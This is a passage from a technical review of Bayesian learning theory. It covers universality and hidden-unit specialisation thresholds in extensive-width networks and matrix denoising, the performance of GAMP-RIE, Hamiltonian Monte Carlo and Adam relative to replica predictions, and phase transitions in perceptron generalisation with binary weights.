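At a rank ratio of 1/2 and λ = 4, the solution is q ≈ 0.38 and the predicted error is about 0.32, which cannot be optimal because the RIE achieves 0.249. The formula fails here because it ignores how the entries of XXᵀ depend on one another. With q = 0, the formula gives the error of the best degree-1 polynomial, which treats each entry separately. At λ = 12, however, q is about 0.999 and the predicted error is about 0.002, compared with about 0.10 for the RIE.

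To combine the two descriptions, Barbier and colleagues take the information to be the smaller of the Gaussian value and the mean-field value. The threshold is the λ at which the two curves cross. At a rank ratio of 1/2 it is about 9.1, and the predicted error falls there from about 0.13 to about 0.01. Taking the smaller value assumes a single transition and is consistent with three general facts: the information is continuous in λ, its slope never increases, and for discrete factors it tends to the entropy of the prior. In the factorisation phase the predicted errors agree closely with the simulations, even where the error is as small as 0.001.

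Sakata and Kabashima had already obtained equivalent equations in 2013 with the replica method. Later researchers rejected these equations because they failed for Gaussian factors, but Gaussian factors were the wrong test because they have no factorisation phase. Sakata and Kabashima's derivation treats the entries of XXᵀ as independent Gaussian variables, a treatment that the later replica calculation for networks improved on.

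### What matrices of this size can show

The finite-size corrections in these simulations are unusually large, even though the largest simulations had 1,800 binary variables, about as many as careful simulations of disordered magnets. For a matrix X with a single column, the correction to the information per entry shrinks as 1/N and, with 1,000 entries, is about a hundred times smaller than in these simulations.

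This shifts the threshold: at N = 40 the drop in the error is centred near λ = 7.2, well below the predicted 9.1. Barbier and colleagues explain the difference with the entropy correction. At this size the information cannot exceed 0.623 nats, and the Gaussian curve reaches that value at λ ≈ 7.2. The explanation is convincing, and the same correction works at rank ratios of 0.3 and 0.7. But it also means that the simulations provide no direct evidence about universality between λ = 7 and 9, since at these sizes the optimal estimator already beats the RIE there. The claim that the universal phase extends to 9.1 therefore rests on the theory.

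At lower λ the evidence is more direct, because the simulated curves approach the Gaussian one as N grows. But simulations with N up to 60 cannot show whether the difference vanishes in the limit or only becomes small, or whether the error jumps or falls steeply. The entropy proof concerns only the failure of universality, and no one has proved that universality holds at any λ > 0 for ±1 factors.

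### Continuous weights that are not Gaussian

The entropy argument becomes weaker as the number of possible values grows. With 256 equally likely values, H is 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5 nats, and at a rank ratio of 1/2 the Gaussian curve reaches this value only when λ is in the millions. For a continuous distribution there is no entropy limit, so the proof does not apply.

A single weight w drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3 has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian weight. As λ grows, the information that √λ w + ξ gives about w increases without bound in both cases, but it ends up 0.18 nats lower for the uniform weight. In matrix denoising, the question is whether any such gap remains when the observer sees only XXᵀ.

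Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it does, and that at high λ an estimator using the exact distribution would clearly beat the RIE for continuous non-Gaussian factors as well. They did not test this. Their simulations relied on fast arithmetic with binary entries, and chains on a continuous space may take longer to converge. A low-rank result by Barbier, Ko and Rahman gives some support. They proved, under certain conditions, that if M grows slowly enough relative to N, the information and the error reduce to those for a single column, which depend on the factor distribution above a threshold. That result does not cover a fixed positive rank ratio.

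Later work appears to have left the question open. Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes a rotationally invariant signal, which excludes non-Gaussian factors with independent entries. A November 2026 paper by He and colleagues cites only Barbier and colleagues for the information limits with non-Gaussian factors, and its own results concern rotationally invariant signals with non-Gaussian noise. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes denoising at extensive rank, beyond rotationally invariant priors, as "largely open".

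## When hidden units specialise and the weight distribution matters again

A network leaves the universal phase when its hidden units specialise. This specialised phase is the counterpart of the factorisation phase in matrix denoising. Barbier and colleagues define the threshold α_sp as the largest sample rate at which the optimal overlap Q between partner units is still zero.

### A second solution overtakes the universal one

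The replica formula is simplest for an odd activation with all readouts equal to 1, because the matrix terms then cancel. The mutual information per inner weight becomes

I(Q) = (α/2γ) ln(1 + (g(1) − g(Q))/Δ) + c(Q), with c(Q) = QQ̂/2 − ψ(Q̂)

where Q̂ is the value for which Q = 2ψ′(Q̂). The solution with the largest free entropy f has the smallest I, so the optimal student has the overlap that minimises I(Q). The first term falls as Q grows, because a student with aligned units can explain more of the variation in the labels. The second term is a cost in entropy, because few weight matrices have a large overlap with the teacher's.

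The weight distribution enters only through c(Q). For Gaussian weights, c(Q) = ½[−ln(1 − Q) − Q], which grows without limit as Q approaches 1. For ±1 weights, c(Q) never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At an overlap of Q = 0.9, c(Q) is 0.70 nats per weight for Gaussian weights and 0.44 for ±1 weights. At small overlaps, it is close to Q²/4 for both.

This also explains why the overlap jumps. Near Q = 0, the first term of I falls only as Q³, because g starts at cubic order, while the other term grows as Q². The universal solution Q = 0 is therefore a local minimum of I at every α. As α increases, a second minimum appears at a large overlap and eventually becomes the lower one.

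For the cubic activation He₃/√6 with γ = 1/2 and Δ = 1.25, the formula gives the following thresholds for the three test distributions. Each network has an error of 1 below its threshold.

| Weight distribution | Threshold α_sp | Overlap just above it | Error just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| ±1 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian | 1.52 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

All three learning curves coincide up to α = 0.92. Just below α = 1.52, the error is still 1 for Gaussian weights but only about 0.04 for ±1 weights. The thresholds for the two discrete distributions are slightly below their entropy bounds of 0.96 and 1.18. With plenty of data, the error for Gaussian weights approaches Δkd/n, the noise variance times the number of weights per example, while the error for discrete weights falls exponentially in α.

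With Gaussian weights, the specialised solution appears alongside the universal one at α = 1.40 and becomes optimal at 1.52, and the two continue to coexist beyond that. Physicists call the solution with the smaller free entropy metastable. A sampler that starts close to a metastable solution can stay there for a very long time, which matters for interpreting the simulations below.

### Two separate causes of specialisation

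A student can specialise either because the weight distribution favours particular weight matrices or because the activation has Hermite terms of third order or higher.

When neither applies, as for σ(x) = x² with Gaussian weights, the data do not determine the rotation of the hidden units, so specialisation is impossible. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* extends the argument to unequal readouts. If half of the readouts are +1 and half are −1, the units can still rotate within each half. For k = 100 this leaves 2,450 undetermined angles, and their number grows as d², as does the number of weights. For continuous readouts, one can group units with nearly equal readouts and rotate within each group.

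These rotations are a much larger symmetry than the reorderings and sign changes that remain for ±1 weights. A tiny hint about the teacher would be enough to select one ordering and one set of signs, but not one rotation, because specifying a rotation takes thousands of angles.

Higher Hermite terms also break the rotational symmetry, even with Gaussian weights. If two units receive inputs a and b, a rotation can replace these with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The sum of squares is still a² + b², but the sum of cubes changes from a³ + b³ to (a³ + 3ab²)/√2. The labels of a network with a cubic term therefore contain information that distinguishes the original pair of units from the rotated pair.

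| | Gaussian weights | ±1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic activation only | Never specialises | Specialises with enough data |
| Activation with terms of third order or higher | Specialises with enough data | Specialises with enough data |

The weight distribution matters in both cells of the right-hand column. In the lower left cell, the weights are Gaussian, but specialisation still ends the universal phase. The universal formula can therefore fail even for Gaussian weights, the distribution its matrix terms come from.

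The entropy bound is enough to show that the upper right cell is correct. For the activation He₂/√2 with γ = 1/2 and Δ = 1.25, the universal solution would give more than ln 2 nats per weight once α exceeds about 3, which is impossible for ±1 weights.

### Simulations with ±1 weights

Besides the activation in the worked example, Barbier and colleagues simulated He₂/√2 and He₃/√6 with ±1 weights, again with equal readouts and Δ = 1.25. The predicted threshold for the cubic activation is a sample rate of 1.11, which is about 25,000 labels for 11,250 weights in a network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units.

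The simulations used an accept-or-reject sampler, as for matrix denoising, and started every chain at the teacher's weights. The results also agree with the theory in the cubic case, where the predicted error is flat at first and then drops suddenly.

According to Barbier and colleagues, because the chains start at the teacher, the simulated points follow the specialised curve as soon as that solution exists, even at sample rates below the predicted threshold, where the chains are in a metastable state. The simulations therefore confirm the error on the specialised solution and show that this solution disappears when data are scarce. They do not measure the threshold, which comes from comparing the two theoretical free entropies. The replica-exchange runs for matrix denoising gave stronger evidence on this point because they measured the information directly.

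The evidence is thinner for more common activations. With ±1 weights and the ReLU or the similar ELU, chains at Δ = 0.1 got stuck before reaching equilibrium. With more noise, the threshold moved to sample rates too high for the implementation to handle.

### Simulations with Gaussian weights

In their first paper on this model, Barbier and colleagues estimated α_sp ≈ 5.54 for the ReLU with Gaussian weights, equal readouts, d = 150, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. That is about 125,000 labels, or 11 per weight. The threshold is high because the ReLU's terms beyond second order have a variance of 0.011, about a ninth of the noise variance, so each label carries little information about individual units.

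They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from two starting points and averaged over nine data sets. Chains that started at the teacher reached the specialised curve, while chains that started at random stayed on the universal curve. Neither kind of chain showed a crossing at 5.54. The authors also noticed small but non-negligible deviations from the theory, for example around α = 4, and could not say whether the finite size of the network caused them.

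For the odd activation tanh(2x), the terms beyond the linear one have a variance of about 0.10, as large as the noise. With equal readouts, the formula then gives a threshold at α ≈ 1.8, where the error falls from 0.10 to about 0.055.

The later paper repeated these tests at d = 200 for ReLU and tanh(2x), with three readout distributions and 12 data sets per point. Chains started at the teacher again followed the specialised solution closely, including at sample rates where it is only metastable.

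The overlaps test the theory more directly than the error, because they show which parts of the teacher the student has learned. One experiment used the activation He₁ + He₂/√2 + He₃/6 with Gaussian inner weights, readouts of ±1, d = 200 and Δ = 1.25. At α = 0.5, the unit overlap decayed to zero, as in the earlier ReLU experiment, but at α = 5 it stayed well above zero and close to the predicted value.

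The same experiment supports the theory's simplifying assumption that, when all units have the same overlap Q, the higher overlaps R₃, R₄ and R₅ equal Q³, Q⁴ and Q⁵. At α = 5, this relation held throughout the run, including before equilibrium. This is good evidence that each student unit aligns with a single teacher unit, since partial alignment with several units would break the relation.

### Units with larger readouts specialise first

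When the readouts differ, hidden units with large |v| affect the labels more, and the student recovers them from less data. Barbier and colleagues tested this with four readout values, ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, each assigned to a quarter of the units. The squared readouts are 9/5 and 1/5, so the stronger units contribute nine times as much variance to the output as the weaker ones.

With tanh(2x), Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the formula predicts that the stronger units specialise at α of about 1, compared with 1.8 when all readouts are equal. Unequal readouts thus shorten the universal phase, and they also narrow the range of sample rates in which both solutions exist.

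The student learns the weaker units later, near α = 5. A unit's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to αv²/(Δ + ε), because the errors in the student's predictions for the other units add to the label noise. The weaker units have a ninth of the signal, but once the student has learned the stronger units, Δ + ε has fallen from about 0.20 to 0.12. By this estimate, the weaker units need a little over five times as much data as the stronger ones (9 × 0.12/0.20). This second transition hardly changes the error, because the weaker units account for only a tenth of the output variance.

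The simulated overlaps, again from chains started at the teacher, show the same sequence. At the first transition, the overlap R₂ of the matrix S also jumps, even though tanh has no quadratic term and so the labels contain no direct information about S. The student recovers S indirectly, by recovering the rows of W from which S is built.

With continuous readouts, the two steps become an infinite sequence of transitions. To find the optimal solution, Barbier and colleagues solved the equations from several starting points, each with a positive overlap only for units whose readout size exceeded a chosen cut-off, and kept the solution with the largest free entropy. For the ReLU with Gaussian readouts, they grouped the simulated units by readout and averaged over 100 data sets. The measured overlaps agreed with the predictions and were near zero for units with small readouts and high for those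 with the largest.

### Checking the threshold without replicas

Nguyen and Barbier derived a condition for the recovery of each unit without using the replica method. They normalise the readouts so that their squares sum to 1, which makes v_i² the share of unit i in the output. Unit i is learnable when

(n/d) v_i²/(Δ + ε) > λ_σ

where λ_σ depends only on the activation. Their method is a leave-one-out argument:

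1. Pick one unit i and write each label as v_iσ(w_i·x), plus the output of all the other units, plus label noise.
2. Split the output of the other units into its posterior average and a fluctuation around it. The student can subtract the average, since it depends only on the data.
3. Treat the fluctuation as additional Gaussian noise. It is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, and its variance is nearly equal to the total error ε.
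4. The result is a network with a single hidden unit and noise variance (Δ + ε)/v_i², for which the optimal overlap follows from a one-variable formula.

With λ standing for the left-hand side of the condition, the overlap q_i is the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

λg(q) + q + ln(1 − q)

The first term increases with alignment with the teacher. For Gaussian weights, the remaining terms are −2c(q), the same entropy penalty as in the replica formula. λ_σ is the smallest λ at which some positive q matches the value at q = 0. For the cubic activation He₃/√6, λ_σ ≈ 1.46, and the overlap jumps there from 0 to about 0.65.

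Each unit's error depends on ε, the sum of v_i²(g(1) − g(q_i)) over all units, so the equations for all units have to be solved together. In the cubic example with equal readouts and Δ = 1.25, (n/d)v_i² = α/γ. If no unit is aligned, ε = 1 and the condition requires α > 1.64. If all units are already aligned, ε is smaller and a solution exists from α = 1.44. Between these values both solutions are consistent, and comparing their free entropies puts the transition at α = 1.52. Nguyen and Barbier found a single solution in all their experiments, but they note that several can exist in general and give a method for choosing between them.

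For readouts with a limiting distribution, their equations reproduce the replica result. This is a useful check because the two derivations handle the interactions between units differently. Both still assume that sums over many units are Gaussian and that overlaps concentrate around fixed values, so they are not fully independent. Nguyen and Barbier proved only one of their assumptions, that the overlaps between different units are small, and only for equal readouts.

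Their numerical test used tanh(2x) with d = 200, k = 100, Δ = 0.04 and readouts proportional to i^(−0.3), averaged over nine runs. The measured errors and overlaps matched the predictions. But each run started with the units predicted to be learnable set to the teacher's weights and the others set randomly, so the runs could not test which units are learnable.

Two restrictions limit what this approach can show about universality. First, the teacher's weight matrix has orthonormal rows, which gives the same limiting error as independent Gaussian weights but does not cover ±1 weights. Second, the activation must have no quadratic term. With a quadratic term, the many small overlaps that add up to R₂ matter, so one cannot isolate a single unit and treat the rest as independent noise. In the earlier paper on extensive-width Bayesian networks, a standard leave-one-out calculation is likewise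 not expected to be exact in that case.

The restriction also affects the jumps, which occur because g starts at cubic order, as in the replica formula. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Nguyen and Barbier find no transition, and for |x| they find a continuous one.

### From one threshold to a staircase

If no two readouts are equal, the units become learnable one after another, and the error falls in small steps. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable units the effective width k_c. Each learned unit contributes an error of order d/n, and each unlearned unit contributes one of order v_i². When the readouts decay as i^(−β) with β > 1/2, k_c grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches k, and the error scales as k_c d/n throughout. For β = 1, the error therefore falls as n^(−1/2) while the student is still learning new units, and as 1/n afterwards.

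If the readout distribution has no largest value, as with a Gaussian, some units have readouts large enough to satisfy the condition at any α > 0. Taken literally, the theory then gives a universal phase of zero length.

The departure from universality is small when data are scarce. For tanh(2x) with Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, λ_σ is about 19. At α = 0.2, only units with |v| above about 3.1 qualify for specialisation. They make up 0.2% of all units and account for 2% of the output variance, and a network with 100 hidden units would usually have none. At α = 0.5, about 5% of the units qualify, and they account for more than a quarter of the variance. Universality therefore becomes gradually less accurate with Gaussian readouts, whereas with equal readouts it fails at a sharp threshold.

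### Two hidden layers

Barbier and colleagues extended the replica formula to a teacher with two hidden layers, whose weight matrices are W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾, for activations without a quadratic term. The first layer affects the output through the second, so the effective readouts of its units are the entries of W⁽²⁾ᵀv/√k₂. Each entry is a sum over many second-layer weights, so by the central limit theorem it is Gaussian whatever the distribution of those weights.

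The first layer therefore has strong and weak units even if all the true readouts are equal. Its strongest units specialise at low sample rates, and the others specialise gradually as the rate increases. The second layer can specialise only once the first has begun to, because in the formula the overlap in W⁽²⁾ can be non-zero only if the overlap in W⁽¹⁾ is non-zero.

The product W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾ plays a role similar to that of S in a network with one hidden layer. It appears in the output through the linear part of the first activation, and the student can learn it partly independently of its two factors. The theory therefore needs a separate overlap for it.

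The simulations used tanh(2x), rescaled to unit variance, with d = 200, 100 units in each hidden layer and Δ = 0.2. Errors and overlaps averaged over 20 data sets, again from chains started at the teacher, agreed with the predictions. With equal readouts, the student learns the second layer and the product together in an abrupt transition near α = 2.8. With Gaussian readouts, the transition is smooth, and specialisation in the second layer starts with the weights that connect units with large readouts to first-layer units with large effective readouts. It spreads to weaker connections as α grows.

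All the first-layer units specialise at large enough α, including those with effective readouts near zero, unlike the weak units of a network with one hidden layer. The effective readouts enter the output's covariance differently from true readouts, and the second layer's nonlinear terms also carry information about these units.

For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues considered only activations without linear and quadratic terms. These networks have no effective readouts to separate the layers, and all layers specialise at the same α, although the overlaps are smaller in deeper layers. Deeper teachers also require more data per layer.

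Nguyen and Barbier adapted the two-layer formula to ordered readouts and found that nothing is learnable until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. At that scale, the first layer and the strongest units of the second become learnable in a single jump. Beyond it, the error scales as k₁d/n for every readout distribution.

All these simulations with two or more hidden layers used Gaussian inner weights. The formula predicts a solution at low α that does not depend on the weight distribution, but no one has tested this prediction with ±1 weights.

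### Where the formula disagrees with a theorem

The unresolved mismatch of about 1% in free entropy, for σ(x) = x² with Gaussian weights and small γ, does not appear in the first paper by Barbier and colleagues. That paper used a rougher description of the specialised phase, which treats the entries of S as independent. In this case, the specialised solution's free entropy was always lower than the universal solution's, in agreement with the theorem. The later description is more accurate in general, but it seems to slightly overestimate the specialised solution's free entropy here.

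This affects a predicted threshold more when the two free-entropy curves cross at a shallow angle. For the ReLU at Δ = 0.1, the curves are nearly parallel around α = 5.5, because the universal and specialised errors are only about 0.018 and 0.011, both small compared with the noise. A 1% error in one of the free entropies would move the crossing by about 0.7 in α, so the estimate of 5.54 is good to perhaps one significant digit. Thresholds for odd activations are much more reliable, because the matrix terms are absent.

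## Training algorithms that stay on the universal curve

The threshold α_sp applies to a student with unlimited computing time. Beyond it, the universal solution remains as a metastable state, and algorithms that start with no knowledge of the teacher tend to end up there. Several practical algorithms stall at an error close to the universal curve, even though a lower error is possible.

### GAMP-RIE step by step

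Maillard and colleagues designed GAMP-RIE for networks with σ(x) = x² and Gaussian weights. The name joins generalised approximate message passing, which extracts a noisy estimate of a matrix from the labels, to the rotationally invariant estimator, which cleans that estimate. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* extends the algorithm to other activations. In the earlier notation, with S for the teacher's quadratic matrix and Φ for the matrix built from an input, it works as follows:

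1. Subtract the average label, which removes the constant term.
2. Estimate the linear term by ridge regression and subtract its predictions. With n proportional to d², the error of this step vanishes.
3. Divide the remainder by μ₂/2. Each label is now Tr(ΦS) plus noise of variance Δ̃ = 4(Δ + g(1))/μ₂², which counts all the cubic and higher terms as noise.
4. Start from a random guess Ŝ and predict every label as Tr(ΦŜ), with a correction because earlier rounds built Ŝ from the same labels.
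5. Multiply each prediction error by its matrix Φ, add up the results, and form R = Ŝ + (d/2n) × (this sum).
6. Clean R with the RIE to obtain a new Ŝ, and go back to step 4 until Ŝ stops changing.

Step 5 works because, on average over random inputs, the added term equals S − Ŝ. The matrix R is therefore S plus noise, and this noise behaves like the Gaussian noise in matrix denoising. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4α/(Δ̃ + V), where V is the variance of the error in predicting Tr(ΦS) from the current Ŝ.

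Only step 6 could depend on the weight distribution, because it requires some description of S. The RIE uses only the limiting eigenvalue distribution of S, which is the same for every weight distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Even if a user knows that the weights are ±1, the algorithm cannot use this information.

Substituting V = 2 mmse_S and the value of Δ̃ gives a signal-to-noise ratio of αμ₂²/(Δ + ε), which is the equation for R̂₂ in the universal solution. Each round of the algorithm therefore corresponds to one step of solving the universal equations by repeated substitution. In the earlier example at α = 1.67, the error starts at 1.17, falls to about 0.49 after one round and reaches its final value of 0.42 after two.

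This correspondence assumes that the algorithm behaves as it would if the matrices Φ had independent Gaussian entries. It also requires the equations to have a single solution, as they did in every test either group ran. For an odd activation, μ₂ is zero, so only the linear estimate remains, which gives the flat part of the universal curve.

### The match beyond the threshold

With ±1 weights, GAMP-RIE follows the universal solution at all sample rates. Barbier and colleagues found the same for Gaussian weights, with d = 200, Δ = 0.1, the ReLU and tanh(2x) activations, and three readout distributions. In the worked example at α = 3.13, the universal solution assigns 1.06 nats to each weight, but a ±1 weight can carry at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The information value is therefore meaningless there, but GAMP-RIE still achieves the predicted error of 0.31.

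Treating the higher terms as noise is wrong for the optimal student above α_sp, because a student that recovers the hidden units can predict those terms. It is still correct for GAMP-RIE, which does not estimate individual units.

For ±1 weights, GAMP-RIE can reach a lower error than a sampler that knows the weight distribution. With ReLU or ELU activations and Δ = 0.1, accept-or-reject chains started at random got stuck at errors above the universal curve, while GAMP-RIE stayed on it.

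Replacing the RIE in step 6 with a denoiser that uses the ±1 values may not improve the algorithm. In matrix denoising, chains from random starts did no better than the RIE, even where a better estimate existed. The same researchers therefore tend to believe that no efficient improvement is possible without strong side information about the teacher.

Methods with fixed features have a similar limit. Barbier and colleagues note that GAMP-RIE performs as well as an optimally regularised kernel. They also fitted a linear model to random features, using about three times as many features as the network has parameters, and its error was higher than that of the optimal network.

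### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random starts

GAMP-RIE by construction cannot specialise, but a posterior sampler can. Given enough time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo must reach the state that dominates the posterior, wherever it starts. Barbier and colleagues ran it from random weights, with Gaussian teachers and sample rates at which the specialised solution is optimal. One set of runs used the ReLU with α = 3 and four readout values, and another used tanh(2x) with α = 2.5 and equal readouts.

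In both cases the error fell quickly to the universal value and, when d was large, stopped there abruptly before moving slowly towards the specialised value. The number of updates needed to leave this plateau grew steeply with d, exponentially according to the researchers. In smaller networks the plateau can be short enough to miss. In the earlier paper, chains from random starts at d = 150 reached the specialised error for tanh(2x) with equal readouts, unlike the ReLU chains described above.

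The plotted quantity is half the squared error of a single sample, which equals the Bayes-optimal error only at equilibrium. A chain on a plateau has not reached equilibrium, so Barbier and colleagues had to assume that the teacher is also indistinguishable from a sample within a metastable state. They measured deviations from this symmetry during the runs and found that it held once a chain had settled in either a stable or a metastable state. While the error is still falling, half the single-sample error is only a rough guide.

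**A sampler with the wrong weight distribution.** Barbier and colleagues also drew the teacher's weights from ±1 while the sampler assumed Gaussian weights. They observed the same behaviour, with the plateau at the universal error. Universality therefore extends to the metastable state, since the plateau does not depend on the teacher's weight distribution even when the student assumes the wrong one.

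The run does not show that every sampler would stop at that error. A Gaussian sampler cannot favour ±1 weights, and the frozen accept-or-reject chains, which did use the ±1 values, ended with higher errors.

### Adam's two plateaus

Practitioners usually train networks with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training error. It does not sample from a posterior or use a weight distribution. Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train networks from random starts on data from Gaussian teachers with equal readouts, at α = 5, γ = 0.5 and a very low noise variance of 10⁻⁴. The student also had to learn the readouts.

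The test error levelled off at twice the universal error for the ReLU and close to the universal error for tanh(2x). In both cases, the number of updates needed to improve further grew exponentially with d.

A single posterior sample in the metastable state would have twice the universal error. Barbier and colleagues take this as evidence that Adam approximately samples the posterior, as far as a feasible number of updates allows. Maillard and colleagues had seen a similar effect in networks with σ(x) = x² and no label noise. Plain gradient descent reached twice the Bayes-optimal error, and averaging the predictions from many random starts brought the error close to the optimum. In that model the universal curve is optimal, so no algorithm could do better.

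The result for tanh(2x) needs another explanation. The activation's nonlinear terms have a variance of about 0.10. A posterior sample that has not specialised has its own nonlinear terms, unrelated to the teacher's, so its error is about 0.20. Adam's error, near 0.10, implies that its network adds almost no nonlinear part and behaves like a linear model. This is plausible because, without specialisation, the student can learn only the linear term, and a linear method is enough for that. For the ReLU, the student can also learn part of the quadratic term, and there the optimiser does worse than the posterior average.

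### Averaging samples and widening the student

The factor of two is a special case of a formula for averages of several samples. If ε is the Bayes-optimal error, which is the variance of a single sample's output, the average of s independent samples has variance ε/s. The expected squared difference between this average and the teacher's output is

ε + ε/s = ((s + 1)/s) ε

A single sample gives an error of 2ε, two give 1.5ε, and five give 1.2ε. The error approaches ε as the number of samples s grows. If the symmetry between teacher and samples also holds in the metastable state, the same formula applies there, with ε equal to the universal error.

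Barbier and colleagues tested this with ReLU activations, d = 200, α = 4, Δ = 0.03 and a teacher with 100 hidden units and equal readouts. Averages of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples agreed with the formula on the plateau. They then trained students of various widths with Adam on the same kind of data. A student with 500 hidden units, five times the teacher's width, reached the error predicted for an average of five samples.

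The proposed explanation is that the wide student in effect contains five networks of the teacher's size, each a separate sample from the metastable state, and that the readouts average them. The evidence is that the error levels agree, but this doesn't show that the 500 units divide into five such groups.

Widening the student thus removes the factor of two with modest extra resources. At these sizes, the student has 100,000 inner weights and trains on 160,000 labels. According to the formula, even a much wider student would approach the universal error but not go below it. None of these runs reached the specialised error.

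### Exponential growth or a power law

Whether the plateau matters for large networks depends on how the escape time changes with d. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* measures this dependence for the ReLU at γ = 0.5, α = 5 and Δ = 10⁻⁴. At this low noise level, the predicted thresholds are all below 0.25, so these networks are deep in the specialised phase. The universal error is about 0.0122, over a thousand times the optimal error of 0.000011.

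The researchers counted the Adam updates needed to bring the test error below a chosen threshold lower than the universal error. They fixed the readouts to the teacher's values, picked the fastest batch size for each d, and averaged over ten data sets. They fitted these counts with an exponential in d and with a power of d. The table gives χ² for each fit (smaller is better) at thresholds of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012.

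| Readouts | Exponential in d | Power of d |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6, 9.0, 21.1 | 32.3, 26.5, 61.1 |
| ±1 | 4.5, 6.8, 12.7 | 12.0, 17.4, 16.0 |
| Uniform between −√3 and √3 | 5.1, 1.4, 4.2 | 8.3, 8.6, 3.8 |
| Gaussian | 2.7, 0.8, 3.0 | 0.6, 2.3, 1.4 |

For the two discrete distributions, the exponential fits better than the other simple description at every level, but its fit worsens as the level approaches the universal error, so it may not be accurate.

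The same paper repeats the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for the activation in the worked example with Δ = 0.1 and α = 1. The researchers tracked the overlap R₂ between student and teacher, which is meaningful even out of equilibrium. With equal readouts, R₂ slowed near the universal value of 0.883, as predicted, before rising towards 0.941. For equal and ±1 readouts, the misfit was 1.1 to 2.2 for the exponential fit and 6.4 to 8.6 for the power-law fit. The final values of R₂ differed from the prediction by about 1%, and the researchers could not say whether this came from the finite size of the networks or a flaw in the theory.

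The results for continuous readouts are inconclusive. With Gaussian readouts, the power law fits Adam's times better at two of the three levels, and for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the two fits are about equally good. The training curves are also smoother, without the long plateaus. In a separate test with Gaussian readouts, d = 150 and many samples, Adam reached an error below twice the universal value, although the researchers kept its best test result from each run, which favors Adam.

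An easier task would be consistent with the theory, in which units with large readouts specialise first and each step changes the error only slightly. Barbier and colleagues say larger simulations are needed to settle the question.

### Why failed searches do not prove hardness

For discrete readouts, the experiments suggest that the tested algorithms find worse solutions in a feasible time than the data allow. Chains started at the teacher show that a much better solution exists and is stable, but Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo take far too long to find it from random starts in large networks. For ±1 weights, accept-or-reject chains from random starts did not find it at all. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time method can achieve a lower error than the universal one.

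The experiments cannot establish this, because an exponential and a power law are hard to tell apart over a limited range of network sizes, and the tests cover only a few algorithms. Most of these algorithms move through weight space in small steps, so they are prone to getting trapped in a metastable state.

Phase retrieval, the simpler case of a single hidden unit with σ(x) = x², shows how a gap of this kind can close. Maillard and colleagues recount that, without label noise and with Gaussian weights, the data determine the unit once n exceeds d, but approximate message passing needs n of about 1.13d. In 2021, Song and co-workers found a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds from n = d. It is not robust to noise, however, and all the networks above that showed a gap between the universal and specialised errors had noisy labels.

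## Models and weight distributions outside the two-moment rule

Specialisation ends a universal phase, but some models have no such phase, or only a trivial one, because a step of the universality argument fails from the start. The argument assumes that each weight affects the data only through sums over many hidden units, and that the weights are independent, with zero mean and finite variance.

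### One hidden unit

The perceptron is a network with a single unit. In its simplest form, a teacher with weights w labels each input x with the sign of w·x and adds no noise. The teacher has only d weights, so a number of training examples n proportional to d is enough to learn them individually.

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved a formula for models of this kind that physicists had previously obtained with the replica method. Under technical assumptions, the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, divided by d, tends to

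max over q, min over r of: ψ(r) + (n/d)Ψ(q) − rq/2

Here q is the overlap between the teacher's weights and a posterior sample. The function Ψ describes a single label and does not involve the weight distribution. The function ψ is the single-weight free entropy from the replica formula for networks. Each weight is therefore as hard to estimate as if the student observed it by itself with Gaussian noise added.

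The network formula also contains ψ, but its r stays at zero until specialisation because information about individual units starts at cubic order in the overlap. A perceptron has only one unit, and its labels correlate directly with w·x, so Ψ grows linearly with q and r is positive whenever n/d is positive. For small n/d, r is about (2/π)(n/d).

Solving the equations gives the lowest achievable share of misclassified new inputs:

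| n/d | Gaussian weights | ±1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Just below 1.249 | 22.9% | 18.6% |
| Just above 1.249 | 22.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 0 |

The two columns differ from the start, but only slightly when r is small, because ψ is then almost the same for all centred distributions with unit variance.

The student of a ±1 teacher jumps to perfect generalisation at n/d ≈ 1.249. Counting bits roughly explains this threshold. The d binary weights contain d bits, and each label carries at most one bit, so the student needs at least d labels. It needs somewhat more because later labels are partly predictable from earlier ones, and the labels up to the jump supply only about 0.80 bits each on average.

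Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found such a jump for discrete weights, by analysis and simulation, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). They also found that at intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable state, just as the specialised and universal solutions coexist in wide networks.

Rigorous bounds soon followed. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that at n/d = 2.0821 it is very unlikely that any other ±1 perceptron fits all the examples. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the expected number of such perceptrons tends to zero when n/d is above 1.448 and grows exponentially with d when n/d is below it.

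The value 1.448 follows from a short calculation. A candidate whose overlap with the teacher is R agrees with it on a random input with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. The number of candidates with this overlap is about exp(dH(R)), where H(R) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + R)/2. The expected number that fit all n examples is therefore

exp(d[H(R) + (n/d) ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)])

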